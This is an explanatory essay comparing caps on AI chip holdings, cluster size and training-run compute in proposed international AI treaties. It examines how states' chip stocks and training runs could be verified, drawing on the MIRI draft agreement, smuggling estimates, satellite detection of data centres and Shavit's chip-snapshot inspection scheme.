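# Limits on chip holdings and cluster size versus limits on individual training runs

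## What would each kind of limit restrict?

Most proposals for an international agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) would do so by limiting computing power. Developers make the most capable AI systems by running enormous computations on specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can manufacture. A treaty would struggle to control software, because anyone can copy it and send it across a border at almost no cost. Chips are easier to find and count. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and very hard to produce.

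An agreement could limit hardware, meaning the number of chips that a state may own or the number that it may connect together, or it could limit the computation used to train any single AI model. Writers on AI policy often call both hardware and computation "compute", as the Institute for Law & AI does in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. But the two limits would place quite different demands on a state and on the people who check its compliance.

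### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work. US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Analysts express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. A cluster is a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one task.

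Clusters are used for training and inference. An AI model is a collection of numbers, hundreds of billions or more, and training gradually adjusts them until the model performs well. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains one model. Developers usually begin with a long run, called pre-training, and follow it with shorter ones, called post-training, that adapt the model to particular tasks. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who has counted a state's chips knows how fast the state can compute but not what it is computing.

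The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, while the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats the size of a run as a rough proxy for what the resulting model can do, and the speed of a cluster as a sign of its capacity for large runs. A slow cluster can still complete a large run if it has enough time, just as a slow vehicle can still make a long journey.

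### Three limits and the formula that links them

A **holdings cap** limits the number of AI chips a state may have, or their total computing speed, whatever it uses them for. A **cluster-size cap** limits how many chips a state may network to work together, but not how many it may have in total. A **run cap** limits the number of FLOP that anyone may use in a single training run. Under a run cap alone, a state may buy any number of chips, link them however it likes and use them for inference around the clock.

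One formula connects the three:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A cap on holdings or cluster size restricts the number of chips on the right-hand side, while a run cap restricts the product on the left. The share of speed achieved is always below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or each other. MIRI's researchers, whose draft treaty appears below, call 50 percent realistic but optimistic, so 40 percent is a reasonable working figure.

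A state with one million H100-equivalents would have a large but plausible stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI that put the world total at 20.2 million advanced AI chips, with 1.12 million attributed to China. At 40 percent of peak speed, the state's chips would together perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. The table shows how long this stock, and two much smaller ones, would take to complete runs of various sizes.

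| Run size | 1,000,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 42 minutes | 3 days | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 hours | 29 days | 50 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 8 years | 5,000 years |

If the agreement forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, the state with a million chips could still carry out about 12,500 runs of exactly that size in a year, one after another. A run ten times over the limit would take it seven hours, less than a thousandth of the year's computing time, and the number and location of its chips would not reveal the violation. A run cap therefore restrains a large owner only if someone monitors what the chips are doing or the state chooses to comply.

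If a holdings cap is small enough, inspectors do not have to monitor how the chips are used. By the same formula, a year-long run at 40 percent of peak speed needs about 80 H100s for 10^24 FLOP, about 800 for 10^25 and about 80,000 for 10^27. A state with no more than 80 H100s therefore cannot finish a 10^24 FLOP run in less than a year, and inspectors would only have to check that it has no other chips. How strict the cap must be depends almost entirely on the size of the run it is meant to prevent. To make a 10^27 FLOP run take a year, the example state would have to give up 92 percent of its chips. To do the same for a 10^24 FLOP run, it would have to give up practically all of them and would lose most of its inference capacity.

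A cluster-size cap falls between these. With a limit of 10,000 chips per cluster, the same state could keep its million chips in a hundred clusters. Each cluster would need 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP and eight years for one of 10^27. Those times hold only if the clusters cannot usefully share a run, which depends on training methods.

A run cap also needs a rule for what counts as one run, because developers could otherwise evade it. A developer could train a large model, use it to write training data, and then train a small model on that data in a run that might look harmless on its own. Aguirre would therefore count everything behind a model's output, including data preparation and the training of any larger model that supplied the data, but not trial models that people examined and discarded. Developers might also reduce the count by switching to lower-precision numbers. The MIRI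 draft prevents this by counting operations either as they are or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher figure.

### What the main proposals would limit

Four proposals set out such limits in some detail. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), is a plan meant to hold off extinction risk from AI for at least 20 years. The other two proposals are Aguirre's essay and the "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table's thresholds for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap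 and Barten's comparison of the plans.

| Proposal | Limit on runs | Limit on hardware or its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP for new models and above 10^23 for further training of older ones; prior approval from 10^22 | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored sites; optional limits on yearly chip production |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above 10^27 FLOP; licence from 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s); licence from 10^17 (about 100 H100s) |
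| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above 10^27 FLOP; reporting from 10^25 | No AI system may run above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s); remote permission for fast-linked clusters from 10^18 (about 1,000 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A ceiling, with no number of their own | Limits on cluster size and quotas on chip production, with no numbers of their own |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe two limits differently from the original sources. They list 10^25 FLOP as a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s only as examples of figures that appear in regulatory proposals and would bring closer scrutiny. They also list Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s simply as a limit on processing speed, but in the essay it applies to the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs, so it restricts inference. Under that rule, the example state could keep all its million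 chips, but no single AI system could use more than about a tenth of them at full speed.

None of these numbers limits a state's total chip holdings. The production quota comes closest to a holdings cap, but it only slows the growth of the world's stock and leaves existing chips with their owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments divide quotas among their manufacturers, and they would also allow limits on how many chips a given buyer may purchase.

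The proposals that set a hardware threshold put it far below what a prohibited training run would need. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster just under the size at which Aguirre would require permission would take about 80 years to reach his limit of 10^27 FLOP. In *A Narrow Path*, the largest legal cluster would take about eight years to reach the training limit, if the speed limit applies to clusters. The hardware threshold therefore determines which chips must be monitored to prevent training runs above the limit.

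Al Ramiah and colleagues give another reason for using both kinds of limit. A counter inside each chip could stop it after a set number of operations, but a developer could split a large run into many small ones that each stay under the limit. They suggest cluster-size limits as one way to catch this. But a developer could also evade cluster-size limits by splitting the run across separate clusters, so they recommend these limits only alongside measures that track total computation over time.

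### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of the four and includes the text of its articles with commentary on each. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the thresholds, and any council member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, and the change would last thirty days.

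The training rules ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run before it begins and show the technical body all the code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. These runs may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The example state would pass 10^22 FLOP after 25 seconds using all its chips, so nearly any serious use of them for training would need a permit.

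The draft agreement allows continued use of models trained before it took effect, but forbids further training on them above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of many of these, and no treaty can recall them. The technical body may also let activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, exceed the limit set by the general ban.

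In a post explaining why it chose 10^24 FLOP, MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. The team would rather limit abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they can estimate the size of a run in advance. Because the dangerous level is unknown, the team chose a figure somewhat below the runs behind strong models of 2025; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The low figure also leaves some room for better algorithms, which steadily increase what developers can do with a fixed number of FLOP. The team calls the choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins.

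The hardware rules start at 16 H100-equivalents. A group of chips above that size is a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together over a network. The threshold is low partly to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over several unregistered groups of chips. A state may own any number of covered clusters, but within 120 days it must find them all, bring them into declared sites and hand over a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

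Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, and a lower limit would be even harder to police. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The second figure is lower than the five years in the table above because they assume 50 percent of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, the owner of an unregistered cluster could cross the permit threshold fairly easily, but reaching the ban threshold would be impractical. This holds only if the 16 chips aren't combined with others. A state that hid a thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16.

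The technical body would continuously check that nobody is using the chips at declared sites for a forbidden run, and the owners would have to switch the chips off if the body could not be sure of this. It would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. The draft also restricts research into better AI methods, because they would otherwise make the run cap less effective. It comes close to capping the chip holdings of states outside the agreement, since members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips.

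This design has a serious weakness, which its drafters acknowledge. A member that openly withdraws keeps its chips. The example state would then be 29 days from a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, and other states would have that long to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members instead dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them, a state that withdrew might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. They chose to leave the chips running so that people could keep using existing AI models. Several provisions are meant to reduce the danger. Gathering chips in declared sites makes them easier for other states to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Before anyone transfers chip-making equipment to a member, the executive council must weigh the risk that the member will later withdraw and approve the transfer unanimously. The council may also limit yearly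 chip production, which would keep members from building up spare capacity before they withdraw.

### Run size in existing law

Legislation already uses run size, but to impose duties on developers rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. The European Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses 10^26 FLOP to define the "frontier" models whose developers have extra duties, and a US executive order of 2023, since withdrawn, required developers to report models above the same figure. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more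 efficient training may make such definitions hard to sustain.

None of these laws forbids a training run of any size. A reader of MIRI's post remarked that MIRI's proposed ban would begin at a tenth of the computation that the EU treats as a systemic risk and a hundredth of what California calls frontier, and expected officials to object to this. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than from an analysis of safety. But a ban has to start below the amount of computation that would be dangerous, and MIRI itself says nobody knows what that amount is. A threshold that only triggers paperwork can be set wherever the paperwork seems worthwhile.

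## Can outsiders verify how many chips a state holds?

A cap on chip holdings works only if other states can check how many chips each member has. Each member would first declare its chips. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, track new chips from factory to owner, and search for undeclared chips. Much of this is bookkeeping, but the search for undeclared chips is harder and may well miss small sites.

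Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that anyone with enough chips to break an agreement must keep them under monitoring. They divide this into three problems, which are ensuring that monitored chips do no forbidden work ("preventing escape"), bringing every new chip under monitoring ("preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and finding existing chips that are not yet monitored ("detecting hidden capacity"). A holdings cap largely avoids the first problem because it does not restrict what the counted chips compute, but it depends on solving the other two. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they reviewed concentrate on preventing escape and offer less help with new and hidden chips.

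### Declarations and site inspections

Inspectors already do something similar for nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. Inspectors measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. They also look for secret facilities, helped by tips from national intelligence agencies.

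A state would declare its chips in a register of owners, locations, types and quantities, like the one in the MIRI draft. National authorities could compile most of it from existing records. Scher and colleagues would have them collect several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors could then check a sample of these records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues would also use customs and financial data (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). For example, if a region imported far more chips than its declared sites needed, inspectors would have reason to suspect an undeclared site.

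Verification is easier because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But all five are American, so their records would reveal little about the chips that Chinese companies own. The five companies also fairly often build data centres abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An agreement would have to settle whether a chip counts towards the state where it is located or the state where its owner is based.

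At each site, inspectors would count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras to catch anyone who removes chips between visits. Inspectors would also check building designs, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure a declared data centre has no hidden room full of undeclared chips. Chips could in principle report their own location, but current chips are probably not secure enough to stop owners from falsifying the reports, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

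### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to count than old ones because so few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative supplier of comparable scale.

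Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories and follow each one through testing and packaging to a declared site. They could also compare the number of finished chips with the amount of memory the three suppliers had delivered. A state could not realistically avoid these checks at present by building a secret factory, because a plant for advanced chips is too large and complex to build covertly. If tracking still failed, governments could halt production.

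Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that these measures would be technically sufficient today. They would also work fairly well under a lower threshold, because inspectors follow each chip individually, whatever the size of the cluster it ends up in. Thieves would need to divert fewer chips to pass a lower threshold, but the method doesn't stop working at any particular size.

Factory inspections can't account for parts that have already left the factories. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and chip dies (unpackaged processors) before US controls on them took effect. A company with such a stockpile could assemble new AI chips without buying more of either part, so a state's initial declaration would have to include both finished chips and stored components.

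### Chinese production and smuggling

China also has its own supply chain: Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. Nvidia's sales records do not cover these chips, so other states would have to either place inspectors in SMIC's factories or trust Chinese records. Koopmanschap and Barten, following the MIRI draft, propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They do not consider whether a government would accept this, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

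Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. About 220,000 of these came from Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier US export controls. Smugglers brought in perhaps another 660,000 (90 percent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be roughly a third of China's total.

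Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the number of smuggled chips. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that never became public, which gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers in China sold smuggled chips and how many each sold, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thought anything from 10 to 80 percent was plausible.

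New cases kept appearing in 2026. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California business owner. US authorities accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, compared with $2.5 billion in the largest US indictment.

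This trade developed under US export controls, and selling the smuggled chips is legal inside China, so it doesn't directly predict what would happen under a treaty. If China joined an agreement, its own authorities would have to report the chips too. But the smuggling does expose a weakness of sales records, which identify a chip's first buyer and not necessarily where it ends up. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, while Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Only a physical count revealed the gap of about 50,000. Treaty inspectors would have to make many such counts, including in countries that had never bought a chip directly from Nvidia.

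### Searching for undeclared sites

Chips missing from the register could be anywhere in a country, so inspectors would need an outward sign of them. The most useful sign is cooling equipment, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare how sites of three sizes would look from outside.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Likely cooling equipment | How well the site blends in |
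|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Poorly: few buildings of its size have such equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Well: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Completely: the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers but only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need towers.

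The number of buildings to check also rises steeply as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records can narrow the search, since a data centre draws power steadily day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

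Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. The evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones. There were only four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and a classifier that normally caught a third of small sites would still miss all four about one time in five. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

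The figure may also be optimistic. Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding every data centre in a country. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and think it may be hard even to tell data centres from industrial buildings. Infrared images might help, because a data centre in constant use stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day. Even so, satellites would mostly identify places to inspect.

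Epoch AI's mapping project uses public information to find data centres. Its researchers look for sites in news reports and satellite images, then study permits and company documents, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the project had identified sites holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, so a dedicated search should find many more. But Epoch AI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that it will miss some obscure data centres, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Clymer's classifier began to fail at 10 MW, a tenth of that size.

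All of this assumes that the owner does not try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. To find hidden sites, inspectors would depend more on people who knew about them. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Small sites would be harder to find this way too, because they employ fewer people who might talk.

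Nuclear inspections have a mixed record of detecting hidden facilities. Baker finds that an early inspection system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon while inspections were under way. Governments responded by making it much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites, and the stronger system has had no known major failure. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the system has faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. A chip agreement that let inspectors visit only declared sites would have the same weakness as the early nuclear system.

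### The chips that nobody tracked

The main objection to a chip count is that it would start too late. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without any registry, and tracking new chips would not locate those. If inspectors track all new chips, they would need to find the old ones only once, when the agreement begins. But a government that expected an agreement could start hiding chips before then.

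Epoch AI's ownership data gives a rough idea of how many could be missing. It estimates total sales from the revenue of chip companies and then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, which left 3.36 million with other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. (These figures are probably H100-equivalents and not physical chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a similar total of 22 million.)

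Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this figure as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Any hidden cluster would almost certainly be far smaller, since many of the untraced chips must belong to ordinary businesses in many countries. A million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 MW, so their owner would have to spread them over at least a hundred sites to stay below the 10 MW detection limit.

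But the bound is less certain than it looks. The figure of a million is a judgement about what further research would find, and Epoch AI traces who owns chips rather than where they are. Its total for China excludes smuggled chips, some of which may still be listed under the company that first bought them, so a chip counted as traced could be part of a hidden stock.

Defenders of chip counting reply that a count can miss some chips, as long as they are too few to make a violation useful. The tolerable number depends on the training run that the agreement is meant to prevent. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take eight years, but one of 10^24 FLOP would take only three days.

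China held perhaps 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. To ensure that any chips still hidden could not complete a 10^27 FLOP run within a year, inspectors would have to find all but 80,000, or more than 95 percent. That seems possible, though demanding. To rule out a 10^24 FLOP run, they would have to find all but 80, and no method described above comes close to that.

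A cap on cluster size also has to be verifiable. *A Narrow Path* sets its ceiling at about 10,000 H100s, which happens to be the size at which satellites become useful for detection, so a forbidden cluster would at least be large enough to notice. The proposals all begin to require permission or monitoring at lower thresholds, from about 1,000 H100s down to 16. Below 10,000, inspectors would rely mainly on sales records and informants.

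The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in more detail for tolerating some error in Plan A, its proposal for a US–Chinese agreement. According to the summary in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more precise estimate that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent (80 percent confidence interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

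Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, 1.4 percent is about 280,000, which would be enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in three and a half months. That error would be too large for an agreement meant to prevent any run of that size. The AI Futures Project can accept it because its plan is meant to keep secret projects far behind the legal ones. The plan lets the legal stock of chips grow while restricting research into better algorithms, on the reasoning that a secret project could copy an algorithm but would struggle to get more chips.

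A strict holdings cap would weaken this defence. If every state had to reduce its stock to 80,000 H100s, a government that had hidden another 100,000 would have more than twice as much computing power as any state that complied. The lower the cap, the greater the advantage a hidden stock gives, and the more accurate the count has to be.

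## Can outsiders verify how large a training run is?

A cap on training runs restricts what chips do, and a data center looks much the same whether it is training a model or running one. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared training run was as small as the developer claims and that nobody carried out a forbidden run without declaring it.

Inspectors can test the records of a declared run, but an undeclared run provides none, so they can rule it out only by finding out what every large group of chips was doing and showing that too little computing time is left over. The example state with one million H100-equivalents can perform about 1.25 × 10^28 operations a year at 40 percent of peak speed. To exclude a run of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 8 percent of those operations. The unexplained share would have to shrink to 0.08 percent to exclude a run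 of 10^25 FLOP, and to 0.008 percent for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors also need some way to check whether a company's account of its chip use is true. This includes claims about inference, which a run cap does not restrict, such as a claim that 50,000 chips were used throughout March to answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work into checking declared uses, looking for undeclared uses of known chips, and looking for hidden chips. A government that wanted to cheat would try to evade the weakest check, so its overall chance of being caught is roughly the chance that this check succeeds.

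### Measuring a declared run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to measure a run. One uses the hardware formula given earlier. The other starts from the model:

run size (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Each parameter active at a given step takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust that parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

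For 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though the gap can reach a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures, and would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a false report. But the developer supplies the inputs for both, so it could falsify them consistently without being caught. Cloud companies' records offer an outside check, but not a very useful one when the developer is also the cloud company. Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared size, but better algorithms would produce the same result.

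### What counts as one run

All of this assumes agreement on where a run begins and ends. Developers now build a model in several steps, and some of the computation behind it takes place in other models. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to favour what worked. The attempts can take far more computation than the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the adjustments would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

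Other steps are harder to classify. In distillation, a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. Under the proposal, the larger model's inference counts towards the small model's total when the training depends on it directly, but the computation that trained the larger model does not. The computation used to generate synthetic data (training examples generated by another model) doesn't count, because a developer can store the data and reuse it for many models. It would also be difficult to measure, since a developer might generate a hundred answers and keep only one. Yet the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation, and Aguirre would also include the training of the model that generated the data.

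Erben and colleagues' rules for counting training compute could create loopholes in a ban. If a developer trained ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combined them into one, the rules would count only the largest, so the combined model would stay at 10^25 FLOP although 10^26 went into it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit this, but see no sign of it so far. Their rules are meant for the AI Act, under which the Commission can designate a model as risky even if it falls below the threshold. A treaty that relied on the compute threshold alone would lack this fallback and need a stricter definition.

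A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests requiring every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate, which would expose the split. But developers routinely train finished models further, so a treaty would need a separate rule for further training, as the MIRI draft has. Some developers may also move to continuous training, which has no obvious end at which to measure total compute.

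### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit's paper sets out a scheme that addresses declared and undeclared runs together, and many later proposals draw on it. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner stores this snapshot, and the chip records a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce.
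2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run behind it.
5. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the training, from one saved copy to the next. If the results are close enough, they accept the transcript and work out the size of the run from it.

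Snapshots are taken at random times so that the owner can't swap in a harmless model just before one. Inspectors repeat only short stretches of the training because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. They can't demand an exact match, since tiny differences in the hardware's behaviour make two repetitions diverge. Small runs need transcripts too, because inspectors can't tell from a fragment of a model how much training produced it. Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the training, and those computers would keep the developer's data hidden from the inspectors.

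One incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so inspectors need to visit only a sample of the chips. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula reduces to two steps:

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

H is the limit in FLOP, a is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the state owns. The chips take f snapshots a day, and M is the number of days between rounds of inspection. The result q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot, and n is the number of inspections a year needed to catch the run with probability p.

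Suppose the state with one million H100s has a limit of 10^25 FLOP. An H100 at full speed performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so a year-long run at the limit would occupy about 317 chips, or one in 3,150. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one in a 30-day round. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a q of about 0.0003. Inspectors would then have to make about 7,640 inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so eight inspectors would be enough.

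The inspection workload depends heavily on the limit set for training runs. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would require about 75 inspections a year, while a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 76,000. Covering the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's world total would take roughly 150 inspectors at a limit of 10^25 FLOP and about 1,500 at 10^24 FLOP. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

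These figures apply to catching a run that reaches twice the limit. Snapshots from before the run crosses the limit show nothing illegal, so inspectors must allow time for incriminating ones to accumulate. To catch a run at the limit itself, inspectors would have to plan for half the size and inspect twice as many chips.

Sampling is easier than proving that a training transcript is genuine, which nobody has a method for. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test with forged transcripts, and a government might use more computation on a forgery than on the original run. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, which might deter a forger but wouldn't prove a transcript genuine. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to separate it from training. Some chips would therefore be exempt, and the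 guarantee would cover only the rest. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

### Later methods and their readiness

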